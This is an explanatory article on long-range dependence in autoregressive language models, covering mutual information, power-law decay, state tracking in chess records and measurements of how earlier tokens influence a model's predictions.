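# Long-range dependence in next-character models and the tracking of state over long sequences

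## Next-character prediction, serialised records and state

An autoregressive model produces a sequence one unit at a time, predicting each unit from the ones before it. The large language models behind current chatbots and coding assistants work this way, as did the small networks that researchers trained a decade ago to imitate Shakespeare letter by letter. Researchers have long studied how much each prediction depends on the distant past, first in the statistics of written English and now also in chess records, computer programs and long documents. The distant past usually matters little in ordinary prose, but it can be essential in a list of chess moves, because the list never shows the board and the position of every piece has to be worked out from the moves.

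### From a prefix to the next symbol

An autoregressive model takes in a prefix, the sequence so far, and returns a probability for every unit that could come next. The network first computes a score for each candidate. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the prefix "So long and thanks for" and only four candidate words. Scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

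Training needs no hand-made labels, because the text contains the right answer at every position. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the unit that came next. If that word is "all", the loss is −log₂ 0.44, about 1.2 bits; if it is "that", the loss is about 3.6 bits. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the average loss over all positions. Throughout training, the prefix is the true text, even where the model would have predicted something else. This is called teacher forcing.

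To generate text, a program samples one unit from the model's probabilities (or takes the most likely one), appends it to the prefix and runs the model again. From the second step on, the prefix contains the model's own output, including any wrong units, and every later prediction depends on them. Under teacher forcing, the model never has to predict from its own mistakes.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karpathy, 2015) illustrates next-character prediction with a four-letter alphabet and a single training word, "hello". The word yields four training examples: e after "h", l after "he", l after "hel" and o after "hell". Given "h", the untrained network scores o at 4.1 and e at 2.2, or roughly 84% and 13% after softmax. The correct letter is e, so a training step raises its score and lowers the others. The latest letter is l after both "hel" and "hell", but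 the next letter is l in the first case and o in the second, so a network that used only the latest letter could not distinguish them.

### Characters and tokens

Karpathy's network was a character-level model, but most current models work with tokens, which are pieces of text of varying length. The University of Washington's course slides *Tokenization* describe the usual method, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a body of text into a new unit until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. Common words end up as one token and rare ones as several.

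Some studies measure distance in characters and others in tokens, so comparing them requires a conversion rate. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, counted 4.79 characters per token on web text for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Across nine collections of English text and four models, their averages ranged from 3.6 characters per token for poetry to 4.8 for web pages. At these rates, 10,000 characters come to about 2,800 tokens of poetry or 2,100 tokens of web text.

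These rates apply to English, but records in special notation have different ones. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues trained models on chess games with a vocabulary of 77 tokens, 64 of which are the squares of the board. A four-character move such as h7h6 takes two tokens. General-purpose vocabularies come mostly from prose, so they probably also split such strings into short pieces, which makes a chess record take more tokens than English text of the same length.

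### Attention and recurrence

Most current language models are transformers, networks in which each position can use information directly from all earlier positions through attention. Each position produces a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. To compute the output at position i, the network compares the query at i with the key at every position j up to and including i, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and adds up the values in those proportions. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) writes this output as the sum over j ≤ i of softmax(qᵢ · kⱼ) vⱼ. The sum has no built-in penalty for distance, so a token 2,000 places back whose key matches the query can receive as much weight as the token just before i.

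A recurrent network cannot look back at earlier input in this way. It keeps a fixed-size list of numbers, the hidden state, and updates it once for each new unit. Karpathy gives the simplest version, here with simplified matrix names, as hₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ), where xₜ is the new input, hₜ₋₁ is the previous hidden state, W and U are tables of learned numbers, and tanh squeezes every result into the range from −1 to 1. The network predicts from hₜ alone, so information from the distant past must have survived every update in between, whereas a transformer can go back to the original token. Both kinds of network lose distant detail in practice, for different reasons that a later section covers.

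### A record and the state behind it

A serialised record is a board, grid, program or history of events written out as a single sequence of symbols. Serialising can put neighbouring items far apart. In a grid with rows of forty characters, the cell directly below another comes forty-one characters later, counting the line break.

The state is the set of facts that hold after all changes so far, and state tracking means computing it. *LEAPS* (2026), a benchmark for long inputs, defines the task as finding the final state q_T, given an initial state q₀ and transformations m₁ to m_T. In one of its tests, the model receives a set of software files and the sequence of real edits later made to them, and has to write out three to five lines of code as they stand after the last edit.

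Chess gives a cleaner case, because the rules determine the state exactly. Take a game that opens as follows, an example from Toshniwal and colleagues:

e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6

This is Universal Chess Interface (UCI) notation, which gives the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. Letters mark the columns, and numbers mark the rows, counted from White's side. White moves a pawn from e2 to e4, and Black answers with a pawn from e7 to e5. Each side brings out a knight, White advances a second pawn, and Black pushes the pawn at the edge of the board one step, from h7 to h6. White then moves a bishop from f1 to b5, written f1b5. Each entry is a half-move, meaning one player's turn.

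Chess books and websites normally use standard algebraic notation (SAN) instead, in which the same game runs e4 e5 Nf3 Nc6 d4 h6 Bb5. SAN names the type of piece and its destination, and leaves the reader to work out where the piece came from. This makes it awkward for testing a model, because after "h6 B" the B could mean White's bishop on c1 or the one on f1. With UCI, Toshniwal and colleagues could append f1 to the record and look at what the model predicted next. The bishop on f1 can legally go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. A prediction of g1 would fit some other kind of piece, since bishops move diagonally. A prediction of g2 would put the bishop on top of a white pawn. That pawn has not moved, so it appears nowhere in the record, and the model has to know from the starting position that it is there.

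Now suppose that each side makes forty more moves, none of which touches the pawn on h6. The move h7h6 is then eighty half-moves back, which is 160 tokens in the vocabulary of squares, or 400 characters with spaces. Black's rook, still on h8, can go to h7 only because the pawn left that square on the sixth half-move, and nothing later in the record repeats this fact. Establishing that the pawn is still on h6 also requires checking that none of the eighty half-moves since then started or ended there.

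*CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026), a benchmark in which models must reconstruct a chess game from its moves, describes the state of the game with 75 labels. Sixty-four give the contents of the squares, and the other eleven cover whose turn it is, the right to castle, captures *en passant* (a special pawn capture available for one turn only) and two move counters. The extra labels are necessary because the same arrangement of pieces can belong to different states. For example, a king that moves away and back again leaves the board as it was, but has lost the right to castle for the rest of the game. A state counts as correct only if all 75 labels are right.

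### Small on average, decisive in one place

Two terms need separating here. Dependence is a property of the data: a statistical relation between symbols at a given distance. The usual measure is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one symbol tells about another. For characters d places apart, Scheibner and colleagues compute it as

I(d) = Σ Q_d(c, c′) log₂ [ Q_d(c, c′) / (Q(c) Q(c′)) ]

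where Q_d(c, c′) is the share of pairs at that distance that consist of c and c′, Q(c) is the overall share of the character c, and the sum runs over all pairs of characters. If characters at distance d have nothing to do with each other, the fraction equals one everywhere, its logarithm is zero, and so is I(d). Influence is a property of a trained model: how much its prediction changes when someone alters or removes an earlier token. The two need not agree, because a model may fail to use a dependence that the data contain.

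Researchers usually report both as averages over many positions. The averages at long range are small, though Scheibner and colleagues still find an effect at close to 10,000 characters. A small average can include a decisive effect at a particular position. Suppose that one token in a 2,100-token document depends on the opening line and the rest do not. Without the opening line, the best a model can do for that token is to spread its probability evenly over 64 options, which gives a loss of 6 bits. With the opening line, the answer is certain and the loss is zero. Averaged over the document, the opening line reduces the loss by 6 ÷ 2,100, or less than 0.003 bits per token. This would barely show on a curve of average influence, even though the opening line determines the one answer that anyone might ask for. Training lowers the same average loss, so a model gains very little from getting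 such a token right unless the training data contain many like it.

One remedy is to score only the tokens for which distant text matters. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) does this with a measure called LongPPL. A reference model predicts every token twice, once with the full preceding text and once with only a nearby chunk. LongPPL then scores the model under test only on the tokens that the reference model predicts clearly better with the full text, leaving out those that remain hard to predict even then. This removes the dilution, but it also excludes any dependence that the reference model cannot use, and state that is hard to compute is the most likely to be excluded this way. Scores also became unstable for texts with fewer than ten scored tokens.

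Records differ in how many of their early symbols affect the final state. If a program sets x = 4 and later x = 2, only the last line affects the final value, but if it repeats x = x + 5, every line does. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* measures this difference with sensitivity, the number of steps in a sequence at which a change would alter the final answer. Sensitivity is one for the first program and equals the full length of the sequence for the second. A chess record combines both cases, since the position of the pawn on h6 depends on the last move that touched it, while the move counter depends on how many moves have been played.

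### The arithmetic of a chain of updates

When every update must be right, small error rates compound quickly. If a model gets each update right with probability p, errors are independent, and mistakes are never repaired, the chance that all n updates are right is pⁿ. A model that is 99% reliable at each step therefore gets through 100 steps without error only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). For the chess game above, which has 86 half-moves, the same model would make no errors 42% of the time.

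Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how long a sequence can be before the chance of an error-free run falls to a chosen level s. This length is ln s ÷ ln p, rounded up to a whole number of steps.

| Chance that one update is right | Chance that 100 updates are all right | Length at which the chance falls below one half |
|---|---|---|
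| 0.9 | 0.003% | 7 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 6,932 |

Cutting the per-step error rate to a tenth makes the sequence a model can follow correctly about ten times longer. An accuracy gain from 99% to 99.9% is therefore large when a model must follow a long record correctly to the end, though it barely shows on a test of single steps.

Independence is a simplifying assumption, which later sections test. Sinha and colleagues adopt it only for illustration, and their own experiment departs from it. They gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked for a running sum, one word per turn, with no intermediate reasoning. Of seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, all but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, and larger models lasted longer. The best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. At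 a constant 99% accuracy per turn, the chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Accuracy per turn instead declined over the run.

Success on long chains can also be higher than independent errors would predict. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of software agents on long chains of dependent requests, found that GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of segments when they were tested separately. Independent errors would imply about 35% success on chains of twenty, but the observed rate was 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, since a chained run does not have to pass every intermediate check again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats pⁿ only as a baseline, because agents can recover from mistakes and errors that depend on one another can push the true figure well above or below it. The exponent also depends on the kind of record. In the program that overwrites x, misreading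 the first line does no harm once the second has replaced it, so the exponent is closer to the sensitivity of the sequence than to its length.

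## How dependence between characters falls with distance in text

In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of an English text from the letters before it. He used their guesses to derive bounds on the uncertainty of the next letter given the previous N letters, and concluded that this uncertainty levels off at about N = 100, or one to two sentences. In 1990 Hilberg reinterpreted the same data and argued that the uncertainty keeps falling in proportion to one over the square root of N. Neither had data for longer contexts. Scheibner and colleagues, who recount this history, used language models and hundreds of millions of web documents to measure the uncertainty for contexts a hundred times longer.

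### Mutual information and conditional entropy

Both standard measures of dependence build on entropy, H, the average number of bits it takes to specify a symbol with the most efficient code. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. For two symbols X and Y that stand d places apart, the mutual information defined in the previous section equals

I(d) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the pair. In this form, I(d) is the number of bits saved by specifying the two symbols together instead of separately.

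Conditional entropy takes in the whole preceding context instead of a single earlier symbol. It is the average uncertainty about the next symbol, given the previous n:

Hₙ = −Σ P(x₁ … xₙ₊₁) log₂ P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁ … xₙ)

The sum runs over all sequences of n + 1 symbols. Extra context never raises the average uncertainty about the next symbol, so Hₙ falls or stays level as n grows. The drop from Hₙ₋₁ to Hₙ is the information about the next symbol that the symbol n places back adds to what the nearer symbols give.

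A chain of two symbols, A and B, shows how the measures differ. Each symbol repeats the one before it with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. If A counts as +1 and B as −1, neighbouring symbols have a correlation of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Each further step multiplies the correlation by 0.8, so at distance d it is 0.8^d. At distance 10 it is 0.107, which means the two symbols match 55.4% of the time, compared with 50% for independent symbols, and their mutual information is about 0.008 bits. At distance 50 they match 50.0007% of the time.

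The conditional entropy of this chain is 1 bit with no context and 0.469 bits with one or more symbols of context. The symbol ten places back correlates with the next one, but it adds nothing to a prediction that already uses the latest symbol.

In the chain, mutual information between characters decays exponentially with the distance d between them. Under a power law, it is proportional to d^(−α) and falls far more slowly. The table compares the chain with a power law that has α = 1 and the same starting value.

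| Distance | Mutual information in the chain (bits) | Power law with exponent 1 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.053 |
| 50 | 0.00000000015 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | less than 10⁻¹⁹⁰ | 0.0005 |

On a log-log plot, a power law is a straight line with slope −α, while exponential decay curves downward more and more steeply. Researchers therefore look for a straight line as a sign of power-law decay.

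### Chains and trees

The two-symbol example is a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Critical Behavior from Deep Dynamics*, proved that Markov chains in general cannot produce a power law. The probabilities of moving from one symbol to another form a matrix, and each step along the chain corresponds to multiplying by that matrix. Its largest eigenvalue is always 1, and the second largest, λ₂, determines how quickly the influence of the starting symbol fades. At long distances, mutual information falls in proportion to λ₂ to the power 2d, so in the example, where λ₂ is 0.8, each extra step multiplies it by 0.64. Chains that repeat in a fixed cycle, or that have symbols they can never return to, can instead settle at a constant level of dependence.

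The result extends to hidden Markov models, in which a chain of unobserved states produces the visible symbols, because two symbols cannot have more mutual information than the states that produced them. These models are equivalent to probabilistic regular grammars, which a machine with a fixed number of states can follow. In practice, a chain could avoid this limit by conditioning on more symbols, such as the last 1,000, but even with a four-letter alphabet its probability table would need about 10⁶⁰² entries.

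Lin and Tegmark's alternative is a grammar that works from the top down. A symbol expands into several symbols, each of those expands again, and the bottom row of the resulting tree is the text. In a simple case, every symbol produces two, each a copy of its parent with a 0.1 chance of switching. Two symbols 1,024 places apart in the bottom row typically have a common ancestor about ten generations up, so the path between them through the tree has about twenty steps. Their mutual information is therefore about 0.0001 bits, the same as between symbols 20 places apart in the chain. Doubling the distance in the text adds two steps to the path, which multiplies the mutual information by about 0.41. Because this factor is the same for every doubling, mutual information falls as a power law, in this case with an exponent of about 1.3.

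The theorem shows that some context-free grammars, whose rules rewrite one symbol at a time regardless of its neighbours, produce power laws. It does not show this for all of them, since regular grammars are also context-free and need not produce power laws. A power law in real text is also not proof that a tree produced it, although *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) lists hierarchy as a common explanation.

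### A disputed curve

Lin and Tegmark measured how dependence between symbols falls with distance in 100 megabytes of Wikipedia, 114 megabytes of French text, 27 megabytes of English articles from slate.com, human chromosome 5 and a Bach partita. In every case it fell roughly as a power law. They noted that poems seemed to account for much of the long-range information in the French sample, and HTML-like markup for much of it in the Wikipedia sample.

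Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2017), in *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?*, repeated the Wikipedia measurement and got the same power law. In the complete works of Shakespeare (about 4.1 million characters) and articles from the *Wall Street Journal* (about 4.8 million), however, mutual information fell exponentially for about ten characters and then went flat. They gave two reasons for the difference. The Wikipedia file was source code with all its annotations, which follow strict nesting rules, and the prose curves flattened because of sampling error, since many pairs of characters are too rare to count reliably.

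Even when two symbols are unrelated, chance coincidences in a finite sample make them look slightly related. Scheibner and colleagues estimate this error as roughly the number of possible pairs divided by the number of samples. Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii reduced their English texts to 26 letters and the space, which makes 729 possible pairs, so the error for Shakespeare's 4.1 million characters is about 0.0002 bits. Any weaker dependence cannot be detected. The error grows quickly with the size of the alphabet. With Chinese characters, the curve of dependence against distance flattened almost at once, and with whole words it flattened after two or three points.

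Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii did find long-range structure in prose when they listed the gaps between successive rare words and tested whether long gaps cluster. In Shakespeare this clustering faded as a slow power law over distances of up to about 1,000 positions in the list of gaps, and in the newspaper up to about 100. They therefore objected to using mutual information between characters to measure long-range dependence, at least on samples of a few million characters.

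Scheibner and colleagues had about a billion samples, which with their alphabet of 93 characters reduces the error to roughly 0.00001 bits. Their results partly support both accounts. Mutual information first drops steeply over 5 to 10 characters, as it did in Shakespeare, and then a weak tail extends over thousands of characters. In C4, a large collection of web pages, the tail follows a power law with an exponent of about 0.12 over at least a hundredfold range of distance, so a tenfold increase in distance reduces the mutual information by only about a quarter. In English Wikipedia the tail is weaker and falls more abruptly beyond about 1,000 characters.

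The natural-language curves in *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) have a similar shape, falling from about 2 bits at distance 1 to between 0.1 and 0.5 bits at distance 512. A curve that stays above zero is weak evidence of long-range dependence by itself, because sampling error has the same effect. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues had this problem in *L2M* (2025), where they measured mutual information between tokens, which have a far larger vocabulary than characters. Their raw curves flattened at long range. They estimated the error as a constant and subtracted it, and the points then lay on a straight line on logarithmic axes, both for books published before 1919 and for Wikipedia, where they had enough data only up to 256 tokens. They chose the constant that gave the best power-law fit, so some of the straightness comes from the method.

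### How much a longer context still helps

There are too many possible 1,000-character contexts to count how often each occurs, but a trained language model's loss gives an upper bound on the true conditional entropy. Scheibner and colleagues call this loss the code length, because it is the average number of bits the model needs to encode the next token. They measured it on 30,000 strings of web text, each 4,096 tokens long, and converted tokens to characters.

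The code length kept falling out to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. It fell much more slowly than short contexts would suggest, so Hilberg's square root overstates the decline, but Shannon's plateau at 100 characters did not appear either. OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 8B agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters, although Qwen has roughly seven to eight times as many parameters as the other two. The researchers trained the fourth model, which had 1.7 billion parameters, on at least a hundred times less data. It did somewhat worse, and its code length fell more slowly at long range. This small comparison suggests that the amount of training data matters more than the number of parameters at these distances. During the fourth model's training, the code length quickly came close to its final value at short contexts but improved much more slowly at long ones.

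Results also depended on genre. Code lengths for English Wikipedia kept falling well beyond 1,000 characters, though less than for web text. Code lengths for poetry were much higher and seemed to reach a true plateau. Scheibner and colleagues could not tell whether such differences come from the genres or from how much of each genre the models had seen in training.

A longer context reduced average uncertainty, but unevenly across tokens. As the context grew, a rising share of tokens became almost perfectly predictable, and these accounted for about half of the total decline. The rest came from slightly better prediction of the other tokens, which were the majority.

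In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues measured the same decline over shorter distances by training models from scratch on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, and TinyStories, a set of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The gap between Hₙ and its limit for unlimited context shrank as a power of n, with an exponent of 0.265 for WikiText and 0.325 for TinyStories. At these rates, a context ten times longer roughly halves the uncertainty that more context could still remove. Different network designs gave nearly the same exponents, which suggests that the exponents reflect a property of the text rather than the model.

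The distance at which a model can detect correlations between tokens depends on the amount of training data. In WikiText, correlations weakened with distance n as n to the power −0.94, while the random error in estimating them falls as one over the square root of the number of training tokens. A model therefore needs about 76 times as much text to detect correlations ten times further away. This estimate applies only to short distances, because the exponent describes the WikiText curve only up to a bend at around 32 tokens. In these experiments, the useful context reached a few tens of tokens.

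### The part that depends on word order

Distant text can help prediction merely by revealing the topic. A page that mentions harbours and sails makes "ship" more likely, regardless of word order. Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, designed a measure that excludes this effect.

He took 449 documents from ten collections of text in seven languages, including fiction, news, prepared talks and spontaneous conversation. He chose 30 tokens from the middle of each as a target. Llama-3.1-8B then predicted the target with no context, and with the previous one, two, four and so on up to 1,024 tokens. At each length, he also tested the same context tokens in random order. He measured perplexity, which is two to the power of the average loss in bits. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely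 tokens.

The contextual persistence function, P(d), measures the benefit of having distant text in its proper order. It is the fall in perplexity per added token when the context extends past distance d, minus the same fall when the context is shuffled. P(d) fell approximately as 1/d, with an average exponent of 1.04 and a standard deviation of 0.15 across the ten collections. A power law fit better than four other formulas in eight collections, and in the other two, P(d) curved slightly downward.

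Two controls support the result. On sequences of random tokens, P(d) was near zero at all distances. Raw perplexity, without the shuffled comparison, still fell like a power law with an exponent of about 1.3, so using it alone would have suggested long-range structure in noise. The second control applied the same procedure to biological sequences, using models trained on them. DNA showed almost no effect. Proteins showed a long-range effect that fitted a power law poorly, and the fit was worse for a model with 2.7 billion parameters than for one with 151 million.

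With an exponent of 1, every tenfold band of distance contributes about the same total influence. A token 500 places back has a fiftieth of the influence of a token 10 places back, but there are more tokens at long range. Summing 1/d gives 2.35 over distances 10 to 99 and 2.31 over distances 100 to 999. In general, the integral of 1/d from a to 10a is ln 10 for any a. If the exponent is above 1, nearer bands contribute more; if it is below 1, farther ones do. The equality is only approximate for real text. When Barenholtz measured the benefit in log-probability instead of perplexity, the average exponent was 1.18, which would make each band's contribution about a third smaller than the previous one's.

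This exponent is compatible with the much smaller 0.12 for characters in web text because the two measure different things. Mutual information measures the dependence between two characters regardless of the text between them, so a topic that runs through a whole page can keep it high at long distances. Barenholtz's function measures only what distant text adds to the nearer text, and only the part that depends on order.

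He also shuffled whole sentences, which hurt prediction only within about the last 100 tokens. Further back, the content of the sentences mattered but their order hardly did. That finding holds for prose, and it is a reason not to apply the law to records of events. In a program that sets x = 4 and later x = 2, swapping the two lines changes the final value, however far back they are.

### Dependence among many symbols

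Mutual information at distance d measures dependence between two symbols at a time, and some dependences do not show up in pairs. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and then sets a third to show heads exactly when the first two match. Knowing one coin tells you nothing about either of the others, so the mutual information of every pair is zero, even though the first two coins together determine the third.

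Mahalunkar and Kelleher (2019), in *Multi-Element Long Distance Dependencies*, tested a milder version of this with artificial languages. The only rule in each language was that certain symbols could never appear in a certain order, however far apart they were. The forbidden combinations had 2, 4 or 16 symbols, and the strings were up to 100 symbols long. Every string obeyed the rule, but mutual information between pairs was lower when the rule involved more symbols, so a pairwise curve can make a strict rule look like a weak tendency.

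Chen and colleagues argue that bipartite mutual information, the information that one whole stretch of text shares with the next, is a better measure than pairwise mutual information. In one of their examples, all tokens in a sequence are identical, so each one predicts every other perfectly at any distance, and pairwise measurements suggest very strong long-range dependence. But the first half gives no more information about the second half than a single token does, so the information the halves share stays constant as the sequence grows. They also constructed two families of random sequences whose pairwise mutual information fell in the same way with distance, although the information shared by the two halves grew as a power of the length in one family and only as the logarithm of the length in the other.

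To measure the information shared between parts of real text, Chen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. They compared how well it predicted the second half of a passage with and without the first half. For the books and for Wikipedia, the shared information grew as a power of the passage length over thousands of tokens. For passages split into unequal parts, the fitted exponents lay roughly between 0.6 and 0.8, so doubling the length multiplies the shared information by about 1.5 to 1.7. For long passages, the estimates were lower with the smaller Llama 3.1 70B and with DeepSeek V3, a model of a different design. Chen and colleagues argue that even the largest model probably underestimates the growth, because models miss the most shared information in long passages.

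### Averages over prose and facts in records

In the two-symbol chain, distant symbols are correlated without depending directly on each other, because information passes from symbol to symbol between them. A falling code length is better evidence of direct dependence. If no character depended directly on anything more than R places back, the code length would stop falling at R, and Scheibner and colleagues found no such point within 10,000 characters of web text. They point out, however, that all the words of a document may depend on a shared hidden factor, such as its topic or style, which becomes clearer as the text goes on. No word would then need to depend on any particular distant word, but the words would have to be very predictable once the hidden factor is known, at less than half a bit per character. Experiments that change or remove particular earlier tokens, which the next section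 describes, can test for direct effects.

A second limitation matters more for serialised records. Like average influence, mutual information can be very small even when a rule fixes a single symbol. Suppose that every file in a collection has 1,000 characters, including exactly two digits, which are placed at random and always match. At any given distance, only about one pair of characters in 500,000 is the matching pair. That pair carries log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, so the average is about 0.000007 bits. This is less than the sampling error in Scheibner and colleagues' measurement with a billion samples, even though the first digit determines the second. The pawn that stands on h6 because of a move made eighty half-moves earlier is a similar case.

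## How the influence of early tokens falls in trained models

To measure how much earlier tokens influence a trained model's prediction, researchers delete, scramble or replace part of the earlier text and record how the prediction changes, or they calculate how strongly it would respond to a tiny change in each earlier token. This influence falls steeply over the first few dozen tokens of distance. It then falls slowly, roughly as a power law, up to the longest distances measured, usually one or two thousand tokens.

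### Cutting, scrambling and replacing the context

The simplest intervention is truncation, which gives a trained model only the last n tokens before a target and measures the loss as n increases. When the loss stops improving, additional context no longer helps the model. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018) tested a word-level LSTM this way. An LSTM is a recurrent network whose learned gates control what its summary of the text keeps and discards. The network came within 1% of its best perplexity with 150 words of context on newspaper articles and 250 on Wikipedia, so the paper put the usable context at about 200 words. The network needed only the last 10 words to predict determiners such as "the", but more than 200 to predict infrequent words.

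Khandelwal and colleagues next tested word order by giving the network 300 words of context and shuffling all but the nearest ones. Shuffling words more than 50 positions away had no effect on the loss, but replacing them with random text from the training data raised it. The network was therefore still using the distant words, but only as an indication of the topic, regardless of their order. A test on repeated words supports this reading. For words that had occurred earlier only in the distant context, deleting all of that context raised perplexity by 12%, but deleting just the earlier occurrences of the word raised it by 2%.

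Some of the damage from these interventions may come from unfamiliar input, because the model never saw truncated or scrambled text in training. With 13 words of context, this LSTM's perplexity rose by 25%. Another group trained an LSTM on contexts of that length, and its perplexity was only 8% worse than with unlimited context. Khandelwal and colleagues therefore treat their measured losses as upper bounds.

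Transformers gave similar results at first. *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* (2020) shuffled the first half of 512-token passages and found that predictions more than 50 tokens past the shuffled part hardly changed. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested contexts of up to 8,192 tokens with the Routing Transformer, a 490-million-parameter model that attends to nearby tokens and to related tokens further away. On a collection of old books, perplexity stopped improving at about 2,000 tokens of context, and shuffling or replacing as many as 6,000 of the most distant tokens did not notably change overall perplexity.

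Distant text made almost no difference on average, but it did help with some predictions. Tokens that had last occurred more than 2,000 tokens earlier kept getting easier to predict as the context grew to the full 8,000 tokens, and predictions in novels and other continuous books improved until about 5,000. In one novel, the model had to predict the "V" in "Chapter V", 2,300 tokens after the heading "Chapter IV". When Sun and colleagues changed the earlier heading to "Chapter V", the loss on the later "V" rose by more than 10 in natural-log units, which means that its probability fell by a factor of more than 20,000.

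### Integration windows

The loss shows only the end result of a model's computation. Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, measured how far back each layer's influence extends. They ran the smallest version of GPT-2 (124 million parameters, 12 layers) on 600-word passages, then swapped one word for another that also fitted the context and ran the passage again. For every unit in the network, they recorded how much its activation changed at the swapped word and at each later position. Averaged over many passages and swaps, and scaled to 1 at the swapped word, these changes give the unit's integration window. The formula that fitted best at every layer was a mixture of a power law and an exponential:

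θ(Δ) ≈ c (Δ + 1)^(−a) + (1 − c) e^(−bΔ)

Here Δ is the distance from the swapped word, c is the weight of the power-law part, a is the exponent of that part, and b is the decay rate of the exponential part. The median c rose from 0.11 in layer 1 to 0.27 in layer 11. The exponent a fell from 1.02 in layer 3 to 0.51 in layer 12, and the rate b fell from 4.4 in layer 2 to 0.7 in layer 6. At a rate of 0.7, the exponential part halves with every word, so almost none of it remains at 20 words. The power-law part, with c = 0.27 and a = 0.51, still contributes about 0.026 at 100 words. In the last layer, the power-law part accounted for about 20 times as much of the total window as the exponential part.

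In the later layers, a word's influence also dropped when the next sentence began, even though the text had no punctuation or capitals. The larger LLaMA model showed the same shift from exponential to power law. An untrained GPT-2 had no window, and its units responded about equally to words at every distance.

### Gradients

Swapping words one at a time is slow, and the result depends on the choice of replacement. A gradient avoids both problems. A model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers. The gradient of an output with respect to an embedding gives the rate at which the output changes as each of those numbers changes. One backward pass, the same calculation that training uses to adjust parameters, computes the gradients for all earlier tokens at once. The norm, or length, of each gradient serves as the measure of that token's influence.

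*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* gives the profile as

G(d) = average of ‖∂s / ∂e_(T−d)‖

where T is the last position in the text, e_(T−d) is the embedding d tokens before it, and s is a single number that summarises the model's output. If a small change is made to an embedding, s changes by at most the gradient's norm times the size of the change, to a first approximation. In this paper s is the sum of the scores of all vocabulary items, averaged over the last 20 positions. That is a crude summary, because softmax ignores a constant added to every score. A token could raise all the scores equally, and so change s, without changing any probability.

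*How Token Influence Decays with Distance* (2026) applied the gradient method to Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout their training, and to Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters. The texts came from Project Gutenberg books and Wikipedia. The median sensitivity at distance r, relative to that of the current token, followed

G(r) ≈ γ + β (r + 1)^(−p)

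with p between 0.7 and 0.9, and usually above 0.8. An exponential curve fitted much worse. The constant γ is a floor, a small amount of influence that does not fall with distance.

Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, measured how influence falls with distance to check an assumption in a theorem about why different models respond to the same tokens. They calculated each earlier token's influence from the gradient of the log-probability of the actual next token, scaled the influences for each prediction to add up to one, and averaged across predictions. In 16 transformers, influence fell as a power law with an exponent of about one half to two thirds. It fell in the same way in models without attention. In texts of at most 2,048 tokens, between a fifth and a third of the total influence came from more than 512 tokens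 back.

The table converts these exponents into plain numbers. The last column shows the total influence of all tokens in a tenfold band of distance, such as 100 to 1,000, relative to the total for the previous band.

| Exponent | Influence 100 tokens back, relative to 10 tokens back | Influence 1,000 tokens back, relative to 10 tokens back | Total influence of each tenfold band, relative to the nearer one |
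|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 10% | 3.2 times |
| 0.67 | 21% | 4.6% | 2.1 times |
| 0.8 | 16% | 2.5% | 1.6 times |
| 0.9 | 13% | 1.6% | 1.3 times |

An exponential curve with the same fall between 10 and 100 tokens as the third row would leave less than two billionths at 1,000.

When the exponent is below 1, farther bands contribute more, so the share of influence beyond a given distance grows with the length of the text. Under a plain power law with an exponent between one half and two thirds, about 40% to 50% of the influence on the last prediction in a 2,048-token text would come from tokens more than 512 back. In a text of 100,000 tokens, this share would be 84% to 93%. The second estimate extrapolates to texts about fifty times longer than any measured, and the exponent may not stay the same at that length.

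### Why the exponents differ

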